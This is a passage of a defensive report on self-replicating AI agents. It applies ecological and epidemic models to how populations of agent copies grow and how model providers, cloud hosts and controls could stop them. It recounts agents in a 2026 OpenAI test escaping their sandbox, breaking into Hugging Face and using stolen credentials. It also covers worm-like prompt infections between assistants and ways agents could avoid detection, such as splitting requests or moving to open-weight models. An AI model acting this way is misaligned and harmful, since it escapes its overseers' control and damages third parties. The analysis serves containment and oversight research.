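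Like *Buchnera*, a file-copying agent carries very little of what it needs. But the agent may be able to switch to an open-weight model, whereas *Buchnera* cannot recover its lost genes. Model providers are obligate partners only as long as the agent cannot switch.

### What happens when partners disappear

Coextinction is the loss of one species because another it depended on has died out. Memmott, Waser and Price (2004), in *Tolerance of pollination networks to species extinctions*, simulated it using two sets of records of which insects and other animals visited which flowers. One set covered 97 plant species and 275 pollinator species in the Colorado Rocky Mountains, and the other covered 456 plants and 1,428 pollinators in Illinois. The researchers removed pollinators one after another and counted a plant as extinct once it had lost every visitor.

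When pollinators were removed at random, most plant extinctions came only after 70 to 80% of the pollinators were gone. Starting with the pollinators that visited the fewest plants did even less damage. In the Illinois network, almost all the plants survived until only the ten best-connected pollinators were left. Starting with the best-connected pollinators did the most damage, but even then the number of plants fell roughly in a straight line, without a sudden collapse.

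The plants did well because most had several pollinators. Only 18% of the Colorado plants and 11% of the Illinois plants depended on a single pollinator species. Plants with few pollinators also tended to share the best-connected ones, which is why losing those pollinators mattered most. But both networks collapsed when Memmott and colleagues removed the best-connected plants as well as the best-connected pollinators. Removing the top 21% of species in Colorado or the top 22% in Illinois was enough.

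The simulations treat all visitors as equally good pollinators, so they may underestimate the damage. They may also overestimate it, because the surviving pollinators never switch to new plants. Vanbergen (2017) points out that models of this kind ignore how much one species depends on another, and that many plants can fertilise themselves. *Plant-Pollinator Coextinctions and the Loss of Plant Functional and Phylogenetic Diversity* replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a probability:

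P = R × d

P is the chance that a species dies out when a particular partner does. It is the product of R, how much the species needs partners of that kind, and d, the share of that need the lost partner met. A plant with an R of 0.8 that relied on one bee for half its pollination would have a 40% chance of dying out with the bee.

An agent depends on its suppliers much as a plant depends on pollinators. But a plant in these simulations needs only one of its visitors, while an agent needs a model, a machine and usually a way to pay, all at the same time. Suppose fifty companies would rent the agent a machine, but only two offer a model good enough for it. Closing both model providers would stop the agent, even though closing 48 of the hosting companies would change little.

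Imperfect checks also work better when there are few suppliers, because a refused agent has fewer others to try. If each supplier independently refuses the agent 90% of the time, the agent has a 19% chance of being accepted by at least one supplier when there are two, and an 88% chance when there are twenty. The best choke point is therefore the need that the fewest suppliers can meet, especially if many agents share those suppliers.

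### Partner choice and sanctions

Biologists call a partner a "cheater" if it takes the benefits of a relationship without providing the usual service. A host can limit cheating by favouring good partners before the relationship begins (partner choice) or by giving less to bad partners once it has begun (sanctions).

Rhizobia are soil bacteria that live in nodules, small swellings on the roots of soybeans, peas and other legumes. They fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy the bacteria could use to grow. Several strains usually share a plant, so a strain that fixed less could still benefit from the nitrogen the others fix. Legumes cannot reliably keep such strains out, so the likelier defence is sanctions, which penalise them once they are inside.

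In 2003, biologists in California and Edinburgh tested whether soybeans impose sanctions on bacteria that cheat. They used a single, normally helpful strain and forced some of the bacteria to cheat by replacing the air around them with argon and oxygen. This left almost no nitrogen for those bacteria to fix, and they fixed only about 1% of the normal amount. The other bacteria received ordinary air. The biologists ran the experiment on whole plants, halves of root systems and single nodules.

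The reproductive success of soybean bacteria that fixed almost no nitrogen fell by about half. If the plant treated all nodules alike, these bacteria should have multiplied faster because they saved energy. Within 48 hours, less oxygen was getting into their nodules, which suggests that the plant limits their growth by restricting oxygen. A nitrogen shortage in the bacteria is an unlikely explanation, because the biologists calculated that even the remaining 1% of nitrogen would have let them quadruple in number during the ten-day test on single nodules.

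Plants that impose sanctions also help themselves. West, Kiers and colleagues showed this in *Sanctions and mutualism stability* with a model in which plants gain by sending more resources to the nodules that fix more nitrogen. A cloud company that closes unpaid accounts also serves its own interests.

Sanctions depend on which other partners are available. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) gave peas pairs of bacterial strains that differed in how much nitrogen they fixed. The peas sanctioned a strain that fixed about 30% of the normal amount if the other strain was fully effective, but not if the other strain fixed nothing. When an effective strain and one that fixed nothing shared a nodule, the peas sanctioned the whole nodule and both strains suffered. Similarly, a hosting company that blocks an internet address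 shared by many customers can harm legitimate customers along with abusive ones.

Sanctions also weaken when the host doesn't need the service. In *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* (2025), plants of the legume *Lotus japonicus* grown without nitrogen fertiliser favoured a nitrogen-fixing strain of bacteria over a non-fixing one. Fertilised plants favoured neither, but they also formed smaller nodules with fewer bacteria of either strain.

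Telling good partners from bad ones has a cost. Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff (2025), in *From friend to foe and back*, included this cost in a model of how a host and its partner evolve together:

f = 1/(1 + e^(−αβ))

w = fβ − kα

β (beta) is the net effect of one interaction on the host, positive if the partner helps and negative if it harms. α (alpha) is the host's ability to discriminate between good and bad partners, and f is how often it interacts with a given partner. The host's overall gain is w, and k is the cost of each unit of discrimination. A host with an α of zero interacts with every partner at the same rate, 0.5. If α is 2, the rate is 0.88 for a partner with a β of 1 and 0.12 for one with a β of −1.

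A stable mutualism is possible when k, the cost to hosts of discriminating between partners, is 0.1. Once k rises above about 0.26, hosts evolve to discriminate less, partners evolve to give less, and the relationship becomes parasitic. Lowering k again does not restore the mutualism. Jäger and colleagues knew of no experiment that had looked for such a tipping point. Companies can reverse their policies much faster than species evolve, but a company is still likely to drop checks that cost more than the bad customers do.

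Cheaters can also avoid sanctions through timing. Within a few days of pollination, yuccas tend to drop flowers that contain many moth eggs, which kills the eggs. Two moth species that don't pollinate avoid this by laying their eggs later, in young fruit. In one study that Pellmyr describes, yucca populations with these cheaters lost three times as many seeds to larvae as populations with only pollinating moths. A company that checks customers only when they open an account leaves a similar gap, because an agent can behave normally until the check is over.

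### Which of an agent's hosts gain from it

Legumes penalize bacteria that fail to supply nitrogen, much as cloud companies close the accounts of customers who fail to pay. An agent that copies itself and pays on time is a good partner by that standard, even if it uses the company's machines to defraud other people. The company's self-interest does little to protect outsiders unless the harm also affects the company, for example through fines, lawsuits or the loss of other customers.

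Companies and people can refuse to help a self-replicating AI once they learn what harm helping would do, so defenders can try to persuade them. Defenders can't do this with the cells a virus infects. What would persuade a company or person depends on what they stand to gain or lose.

| Host | What it gains | What it loses | Relationship | What could end its help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that the agent pays | Revenue | Little, unless the agent causes trouble for the company | Mutualist | Penalties for serving such agents, or rewards for finding them |
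| Owner of a hacked server | Nothing | Computing power, electricity and security | Victim | Learning of the intrusion and being able to remove it |
| Person whom the agent deceives into helping | Perhaps a payment | Perhaps money, or trouble with the law | Between mutualist and victim | Learning who or what they are helping |

A host's place in the table can change. A cloud company that accepts a stolen card appears to be a mutualist but turns out to be a victim when the bank reverses the payment. A deceived helper who is told the truth may stop helping, or may ask for more money and become a willing partner.

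Cloud companies can close an agent's account but have little reason to while it pays, so a warning alone may not be enough to make them do it. Owners of hacked servers have good reason to remove the agent but often don't know it is there, so helping them find it would do more than fining them.

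## When a population of copies grows and when it dies out

A lineage of copies survives as long as new copies appear faster than old ones disappear. Qu and colleagues write this race as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where each λ (lambda) is a rate.

A population of copies grows when its reproduction number, R, the average number of new copies each copy starts, is above 1. Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days on average and lasts eight days. R is then 0.8, and 100 copies would shrink to about 11 after ten generations. If each copy lasted 12 days, R would be 1.2 and the 100 copies would become about 620. Defenders could turn that growth into decline by finding copies a few days sooner.

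How fast a population grows depends on both R and the length of a generation. With an R of 2, one copy becomes about a thousand in ten generations. That takes ten days if a generation lasts a day, and ten months if it lasts a month.

### Copies that work alone

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models when a population of AI agents grows and when it dies out. The model includes only active AI systems that can help add more, so it excludes stored files and idle machines. New members can be fresh copies or existing agents that the population recruits.

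In the simplest version, each of N copies makes its own attempt to add more during an interval of average length τ (tau). An attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ (kappa) copies on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members. Its average rate of change, dN/dt, then follows

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. Gains and losses are both proportional to N, so ten copies and ten thousand copies grow or shrink by the same percentage. A copy lasts 1/μ intervals on average and adds κq copies in each, so the reproduction number R is κq/μ.

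A one-off clean-up therefore only delays the growth of such a population. If R is 1.5 and defenders remove 90% of the copies, the remaining copies make up the loss in about six generations. To stop the growth permanently, defenders have to change q, κ or μ.

### Copies that work together

In Crawley and Tanaka's other version, all the copies work on one shared attempt during each interval. They might divide up the work, specialise and share what they find. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with the number of copies, N. A success adds κN copies on average, as it might if one copy found a way into a large system that all the others could use.

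τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

R is now κp(N)/μ, so it depends on population size. A small group may fail too often to replace its losses, while a larger group of identical agents succeeds often enough to grow. The size at which losses and gains balance is called the Allee threshold. It is named after the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Many species do better in groups, but only some have a threshold below which the population shrinks.

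To work out how p rises with N, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Going one level deeper multiplies the number of paths by B, so the work grows exponentially with depth. They assume that each small increase in depth resolves the same fraction of the cases that would otherwise fail, at a rate ρ (rho). They also assume that N copies do N times as much useful work as one, because the copies explore different branches and share their discoveries. Each doubling of the population then buys the same extra depth and removes the same fraction of the remaining failures:

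p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β), where β = ρ/ln B

Here p_ref is the probability of success that testers measured with a group of N_ref copies. β (beta) is the collaboration gain, and it has nothing to do with the β in the model of viruses inside a body. Setting κp(N) equal to μ gives the threshold:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

The formula applies only if κ is greater than μ. Otherwise the population shrinks even if every attempt succeeds.

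### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose ten copies have a 4% chance of success per attempt, and β is 0.05, so each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by about 3.4%. A success adds three copies for each existing one (κ = 3), and defenders remove 30% of copies during each interval (μ = 0.3). The population needs a success rate of 0.3/3, or 10%, to hold steady, which it reaches at about 36 copies. If defenders remove 45% of copies instead, the population needs a success rate of 15%, which takes about 114 copies.

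| Copies | Chance that an attempt succeeds | R if defenders remove 30% | R if defenders remove 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| 36 | 10% | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 114 | 15% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Removing copies one and a half times as fast triples the threshold, because each doubling of the population adds little to its chances. A clean-up can also have a lasting effect here. If defenders cut a population of 100 copies to 30, it falls below the threshold of 36 and tends to keep shrinking, whereas copies that worked alone with the same R would grow back.

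The threshold is less definite than the formula suggests, because the equation describes the average population. At 36 copies, nine in ten shared attempts fail, and each failure removes 30% of the copies. A success raises the population to about 134. On average, these outcomes leave the population unchanged, but about 73% of such populations would fail four times in a row, leaving fewer than nine copies. Even somewhat above the threshold, most populations could die out while a few grew very large. The average is a better guide if the copies work in many separate teams, because the teams would not all fail together.

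### How far to trust the threshold

The threshold depends heavily on β, and there is little evidence of β's value for real agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the model did. In the invented example, those values would put the threshold from about 132 copies down to about 25. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and the benchmark doesn't require agents to start new copies.

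Agents sometimes cooperate in large numbers without permission. In 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An independent investigation, cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), found roughly 1,200 participants on the board and about 700 agents in the attack. This supports the assumption that agents share discoveries, but does not show how much each additional agent raised the chance of success.

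Agents can also get in each other's way as their numbers grow. In an illustration by Crawley and Tanaka, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to hold steady, and β is 0.035. The threshold is then about 463 agents, but it rises to about 1,714 if useful work grows more slowly than the number of agents. If crowding eventually reduces the total amount of useful work, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents, and shrinks outside that range.

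The main version of the model also holds κ and μ constant, although Crawley and Tanaka note that both could change with N. A constant κ means agents never run short of machines, accounts or other agents to recruit. In practice, agents would probably take the easiest hosts first, so κ would fall as the population grew, and growth would level off.

A constant μ means that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. This seems doubtful for copies that share software, payment methods or habits, since each copy that defenders catch can help them find others. Suppose defenders in the invented example remove 30% of copies when there are 36, and ten percentage points more each time the population doubles. The benefit of collaboration would then never exceed the losses, and the population would not grow at any size. A population that got better at hiding as it grew would instead lose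 a smaller share of its copies.

Crawley and Tanaka therefore don't claim to know whether any current population is near a threshold, but they argue that a test with a few agents cannot rule out a threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that laboratories gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments, measure how success changes, and repeat this for each new generation of models.

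### Earlier epidemics on computers

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White published an epidemic model of computer viruses in 1991, when most viruses travelled on floppy disks. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) describe the model's two main terms in *Computer Viruses*. The birth rate is how often an infected computer passes the virus on, and the death rate is how quickly people find and remove it. A virus can spread widely only if its birth rate is higher than its death rate. Qu and colleagues use the same condition for AI agents.

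White and colleagues also had six years of data from several hundred thousand office PCs. Thousands of viruses existed, but fewer than 10% had caused an incident on those PCs. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to many viruses being below the threshold. Those that did spread usually took months or years to become common, because people mostly exchanged disks within small circles.

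Two of the viruses show the difference between removing copies and changing the conditions for growth. Before 6 March 1992, news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would destroy data on that day. People worldwide checked their computers and found many other viruses too. Reports of infections fell for a few months and then rose again. A virus called Brain, which spread when people started a computer from a floppy disk, declined for good once most PCs started from a hard disk, because this reduced its birth rate. White and colleagues conclude that changes in computers and operating systems had more effect than anti-virus software on which viruses were common worldwide, although the software worked well inside individual companies.

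How computers are connected also affects the threshold. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* (Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie, 2006) showed that a small outbreak stays small if the cure rate divided by the infection rate exceeds the network's spectral radius, a number that measures how well connected the network is. If every machine had five neighbours, the spectral radius would be five. A few machines with very many neighbours can push it well above the average number of connections, so protecting those machines may help more than protecting the same number chosen at random.

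Worms, which spread without anyone's help, left defenders much less time. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, studied the problem in 2003 using data from Code Red, a worm that had infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours two years earlier. Most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw it used. Removal was so slow that Moore and colleagues left it out of their basic model:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

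Here i is the infected share of all vulnerable machines, and β is the rate at which an infected machine reaches others. The infection grows exponentially at first and slows only as it runs out of machines to infect.

Moore and colleagues simulated systems that block traffic between infected and healthy machines. To contain a realistic worm, a system had to react automatically within minutes and cover nearly all the paths across the internet. Blocking the addresses of infected machines requires an update for every new infection. Blocking data that matches the worm's code requires only one update for all copies, as long as the code does not change. A cloud company could similarly close an agent's accounts one at a time or learn to recognise all its copies, though recognition would be harder if the agents rewrote their own files.

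Chance also made the simulated outbreaks vary widely in size. After four hours, the worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but in one simulation in twenty it had infected more than about 80%. Moore and colleagues therefore judged containment by the bad cases, since a system designed for the average outbreak would often fail.

An agent that has to rent a server or move a terabyte of weights would spread much more slowly than Code Red, which would give people time to investigate and remove copies. A threshold based on removal therefore suits such agents better than it suited worms. Agents that could copy themselves within minutes onto machines they had broken into would again pose the problem that Moore and colleagues described.

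### Spread measured among AI agents

In 2026, several groups measured how harmful instructions pass from one AI agent to another. An agent infected this way already has a machine, a model and someone paying its bills, so the results give some evidence about recruiting agents but little about how fast a copy could find a host of its own.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading message on OpenClaw agents in an isolated network. An infection counted as successful if the message changed the agent's standing instructions, took effect after a restart and then spread to other agents. Of 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded. The rate was 84% for agents using Minimax-M2.5 and 40% for those using Kimi-K2.5. With Kimi-K2.5, the first attempt succeeded in only 22% of trials, and up to two retries accounted for the rest of the 40%.

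Zhang, Wei and colleagues then multiplied these measured success rates by five, the number of other agents they assumed each infected agent would meet in one round of contact. This gave R0 values from 2.0 to 4.2. These values count new infections in one round only, whereas a reproduction number normally covers the whole time an agent stays infected.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues forecast that in a network of 40,000 agents, 95% to 97% would eventually be infected at any one time if operators cleaned up 5% of infected agents in each round. If operators cleaned up half, 37% to 58% would still be infected. In the forecast, all agents are equally likely to meet. Real agents may keep meeting the same few others, many of them already infected, and Zhang, Wei and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory.

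*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer to measuring R directly, since its simulations recorded who infected whom. Each simulated person had an AI assistant with a private memory, and the assistants never talked to each other. People asked their assistants to read and write documents, then shared those documents with colleagues or friends. An instruction hidden in a document could enter one assistant's memory, reappear in a document that the assistant wrote later, and so reach the next assistant.

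The largest simulations had 30 assistants and started with three infected documents. The researchers ran each of four models in three of these simulations. For assistants infected in the first 15 time steps, R (the average number of others each one infected) ranged from 1.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6. For those infected in the next 15 steps, R was between 0.4 and 0.9, because fewer uninfected assistants remained. The early figures are based on only 19 to 30 infections per model. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would have been about 1.4.

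Such uneven spread is called superspreading. Of the 318 infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the traceable infections. One document directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and those infections led to others. Widely read assistants were more dangerous, but they were no more likely to become infected than less widely read assistants that were equally active.

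Superspreading makes an outbreak less likely to start than its average R suggests. Across all the models, early R was 1.66. If every infected assistant had been equally likely to infect others, an outbreak that began with one assistant would have died out by chance about 33% of the time. With spread as uneven as in these simulations, that chance rises to about 64%, by a rough calculation. Checking the most widely shared documents would also prevent more infections than checking the same number at random.

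In the main tests, 69% to 100% of assistants that read an infected document adopted its instruction. Only 18% to 55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read were infected, so how often assistants encountered infected documents limited the spread more than their resistance to the instruction did. Clearing an assistant's memory did not remove the documents it had already written, and these could infect it again.

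The spread also relied on the attacker's external server. Infected assistants sent it each new document, and it put back a clean copy of the instruction. In a separate test without the server, infected assistants left the instruction out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first step, and out of about 65% at the second and third. A company that limits where its assistants can send files would remove the main way this attack spreads.

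Wu and colleagues at Tencent tested how readily agents continue harmful work that another agent has begun. In 20 scenarios, four models did harm in at most 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks they took over that were already going wrong. The researchers define R0 as the number of agents that one affected agent hands work to, multiplied by the chance that each adopts the harmful plan. If every agent that did harm also passed the plan on, R0 would exceed 1 when each agent handed work to more than 2.5 others on average at the 40% rate, or more than about 1.05 at the 95% rate. The researchers did not measure handovers or recovery, and say that estimating R0 would require experiments on whole groups of agents.

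### What each kind of control changes

A control has to change κ, p or μ in the formula R = κp/μ. In the table, p also stands for q, the success rate of copies that work alone.

| Control | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking customers' identities, or fixing the flaws that let agents in | Lowers the chance of success, p | A refused agent can try elsewhere |
| Limiting machines or spending per account | Lowers the number of new copies per success, κ | An agent may open more accounts |
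| Detecting and shutting down copies sooner | Raises the share removed, μ | Quiet copies may last longer |
| Making new customers wait | Lengthens each attempt, τ | Honest customers have to wait too |
| Blocking messages between copies | Lowers the gain from collaboration, β | Copies that work alone are unaffected |
| Removing many copies at once | Lowers the number of copies, N | The population grows back if R is still above 1 |

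R would halve if defenders halved p at every population size, halved κ or doubled μ. In the invented example, any one of these changes would raise the threshold from 36 copies to about 383. Defenders can choose whichever is cheapest, and if they make more than one, the effects multiply, as they do when antiviral drugs are combined.

Waiting periods slow the population's growth and give defenders more time to remove copies. If each attempt takes twice as long and defenders keep removing copies at the same daily rate, the share lost during an attempt rises from 30% to 51%. This would raise the threshold in the invented example from 36 copies to about 184. A delay achieves much less if nobody is looking for copies in the meantime. Moore and colleagues describe a proposal to limit how quickly computers could connect to new machines. It might have slowed worms by up to ten times, but they would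 still have grown exponentially.

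## Accounts with model providers and cloud companies

A file-copying agent that pays for the services it uses needs two accounts, one with a company that runs its model and one with a company that rents it a server. Either company can close the agent's account, and the model provider can also read everything the agent sends to the model.

### What each company can see

Each time a file-copying agent has to decide what to do next, its software sends text to the model provider and waits for a reply. The model usually remembers nothing between requests, so the software resends the agent's personality and standing instructions each time. If ten copies use ten accounts but share the same instructions, the provider could link them by comparing their requests. The provider also knows who pays for each account, when it is active and which internet addresses it is used from. Those addresses usually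 identify the hosting company, so a provider that finds an agent can tell the host where to look.

The hosting company sees less, because encryption normally hides the content of the traffic, but it knows who opened the account, how they pay, how hard the server is working and which addresses it contacts. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies plan how to find servers that call model providers often, and then monitor those servers for signs of danger. Searching for frequent calls would also flag many ordinary applications, and eggsyntax expects it to become very hard to tell harmful agents from those that a responsible person controls.

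| Supplier | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What the agent loses if it is cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, replies, payment details, timing | What else the server is doing | Its model |
| Company renting out an ordinary server | Payment details, server load, addresses contacted | The content of encrypted traffic | That copy's machine and files |
| Company renting out graphics processors to an agent that runs its own model | The same, plus heavy use of the processors | The agent's requests and the model's replies | Its model and machine together |

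Agents can make themselves harder to recognise, for example by dividing a task into harmless-looking requests so that no single request gives them away.

The copies may not need to pay for a server either, since a small free one is enough. eggsyntax lists several companies that offer one, including Oracle and Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that in May 2026, one of its agents in a training run used somebody else's Hugging Face credentials to set up a small program there that relayed web traffic. The agent did not copy itself, but it got a machine without opening an account or paying.

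### When a company closes an account

If a model provider closes an agent's account, the server keeps running and the files stay intact, but the agent can no longer plan anything, including how to find a new provider. If its software already has another provider to try, the agent may lose only a few seconds. Otherwise, it recovers only if a person or another copy gives it a new account.

If a hosting company closes an account, the copy running on it loses its machine and any files it hasn't stored elsewhere. The model account still works, so another copy can start a replacement on a different server.

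Copies that share one model account are easy to stop together, and whoever pays the bill may notice their combined charges. Using separate accounts makes the copies harder to stop, but each new account requires another sign-up check and another payment method.

A model provider has already stopped one kind of replicator, the "spiral personas" that spread among users of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI trained the model not to support these personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model and finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, despite protests from users. This worked because OpenAI controlled the weights and the machines and was willing to act, and because no other developer supported the personas. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, anyone with a copy could have kept running the old version.

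### Stolen credentials

Programs identify themselves to a model provider or cloud company with a key, which is a string of characters linked to an account. Anyone who has the key can use the account, and the owner gets the bill. Criminals have used stolen cloud accounts to run AI models since at least 2024.

Agents can find credentials without breaking into anything, because people often publish them by mistake. OpenAI's report describes agents finding six Hugging Face credentials on the internet in May 2026. In July, another agent found 14 in a single public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had permission to make changes on the site, and shared the credentials with other agents. The report does not describe agents using stolen keys to pay for a model.

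A stolen key works only until the owner or the company cancels it. An agent that found one working key a week, each lasting three days, would have no model more than half the time. Copies that share a key lose it sooner, because each one adds to the owner's bill. Companies can reduce the time a stolen key is useful by capping spending, warning owners about unusual charges, and accepting each key only from internet addresses the owner has approved. They have a reason to do this because they may have to refund the owner.

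### Moving to another model

An agent that loses access to its model provider can send the same files to a different model. It is less clear whether the result is still the same agent, since models respond differently to the same instructions. In April 2026, researchers tested this in a "persona self-replication experiment", in which a persona directed its own move to another model.

The researchers took an "Awakened" persona from Reddit, a text telling a chatbot that its purpose was to develop itself rather than to serve people. They first trained a version of GPT-4o on 224 conversations to favour this persona. Running on that version, the persona planned its own copy with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It chose which kinds of users, topics and behaviour the training material should include, and what to leave out. The researchers then trained an ordinary GPT-4o on 50 conversations that the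 two models wrote to this plan.

To test whether the persona had moved, the researchers had each model rate seven descriptions of what it might be, from −2 to 2. The score was the rating for the Awakened persona minus the average rating for the other six. Without the persona's text, ordinary GPT-4o scored −1.08 and the version the researchers had trained scored 0.88. The copy trained on the persona's own plan scored 1.38.

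In a second test, the original persona saw pairs of answers to 50 questions and had to pick out its own. It was right 58% of the time against its GPT-4o copy and 52% against a copy on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Neither result is reliably better than guessing.

The training may have mattered less than these results imply, because the copies in the second test also had the persona's text. When the trained GPT-4o copy didn't have the text, the original persona told itself apart from the copy 98% of the time. When a GPT-4o without the extra training had the text, the persona mistook that model's answers for its own 78% of the time. For Llama copies tested without the text, training raised the score only from 0.25 to 0.42.

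A file-copying agent already carries such a text, so it might keep much of its character on a new model without any training. But the experiment measured style and self-description, which matter less to an agent's survival than whether it can still rent servers and earn money. The researchers also supplied every account and the training service, so the persona never had to obtain them itself.

An agent could also split its work between two models. It might run an open-weight model for any reasoning that a provider would flag, and send only narrow technical questions to a stronger commercial model. The commercial provider would see the questions without learning their purpose.

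Model providers have less control over an agent that uses an open-weight model. Many companies run these models for paying customers, so an agent that loses its account with one can use the same model at another. Each company can still read the agent's requests and refuse to serve it, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model from everyone. If they all refuse, the agent can run the model itself on a rented machine without having to send its requests to anyone else.

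### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents replaced many of the things they needed, but not their model. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could exploit software flaws. In OpenAI's own tests, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. The agents had no direct internet access and got software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

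On 8 July, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They concluded that Hugging Face might have solutions to their tasks and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of its dataset-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They went from one worker to wide control over several clusters in less than 13 hours.

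The agents used other people's accounts and machines to do this. In a statement updated that month, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four outside services. The agents used one account to relay traffic and prepare attacks, used another to store data, and only read information from the other two. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, and used free text-sharing and screenshot websites.

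The agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout. The agents installed only a small script on the Hugging Face workers, which checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results. The script could not plan by itself. Once OpenAI stopped the models, any script still running would have received no new commands.

OpenAI could have used this control much earlier. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. By 4 July, the agents had taken over Artifactory and used it so heavily that it failed. OpenAI took it offline the next day and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents found another way out a day later.

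The agents had been able to reach the internet for 11 days when an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. By 23 July it had shut down all jobs using the research model's family, except for one little-used version that it found on 29 July. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems before anyone traced the agents to OpenAI. The two companies connected the incidents when they compared stolen credentials and found the same outside account in both investigations.

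On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model found a signing key and some code that the earlier agents had left behind from their break-in, and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Closing an account or stopping a model does not remove such material, so later agents can use it.

Anthropic later reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three similar incidents. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environments connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Anthropic managed to contact only two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In these cases the company running the model had better evidence than the owners of the machines, but it did not examine it until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

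In both companies' incidents, the agents were trying to finish assigned tests. An agent trying to keep running would have had a reason to copy its weights or arrange access to another model while it was online. Nobody knows whether these agents could have done either.

### A faster way to stop a model

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the system as one of several layers of protection, and also covers isolated environments and monitoring.

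The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that Control Room acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because those machines store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again. If Control Room itself fails, the most capable research models stop producing output.

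Deciding to intervene can take far longer than 35 seconds. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job until about two and a half hours after that, as 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI now also pauses work automatically if a research model reaches the internet, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This should remove most of the delay, as long as the monitoring software detects the connection.

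Control Room covers OpenAI's own research. For customers' agents, the company relies on other safeguards, including investigations that combine information from several accounts. Neither can stop a model from running once somebody has copied its weights to another company's machines.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

An agent that loses an account can try to open another, and know-your-customer checks would make that harder. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers and collect details such as their address, means of payment and IP addresses. The companies would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

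The rule was still a proposal at the end of 2025. In January of that year, President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on.

Even if the rule took effect, it would be poorly suited to dealing with self-replicating agents. Companies would not have to verify American customers the way they verify foreign ones, so an agent might use an American's identity. The reports would cover training a model, but a self-replicating agent runs an already trained model.

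In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act and sent it to the Senate. The bill would extend export controls to foreign users who reach restricted chips over the internet. Its main purpose is to stop China from renting advanced chips that it cannot buy. It could also make some large machines harder for an agent to rent, but it would not affect the ordinary servers that file-copying agents use.

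OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require AI developers, users and companies that host models to secure the systems they control. The requirement would cover companies that serve open-weight models they did not develop. Securing these systems could reduce the supply of stolen accounts, though it doesn't establish who is using them.

Large cloud companies typically ask for a payment card and a phone number, and limit how many graphics processors a new customer can rent. Some smaller companies ask for less. One participant in an online debate about rogue AI reported renting three machines, each with eight Nvidia H100 processors, without an identity check.

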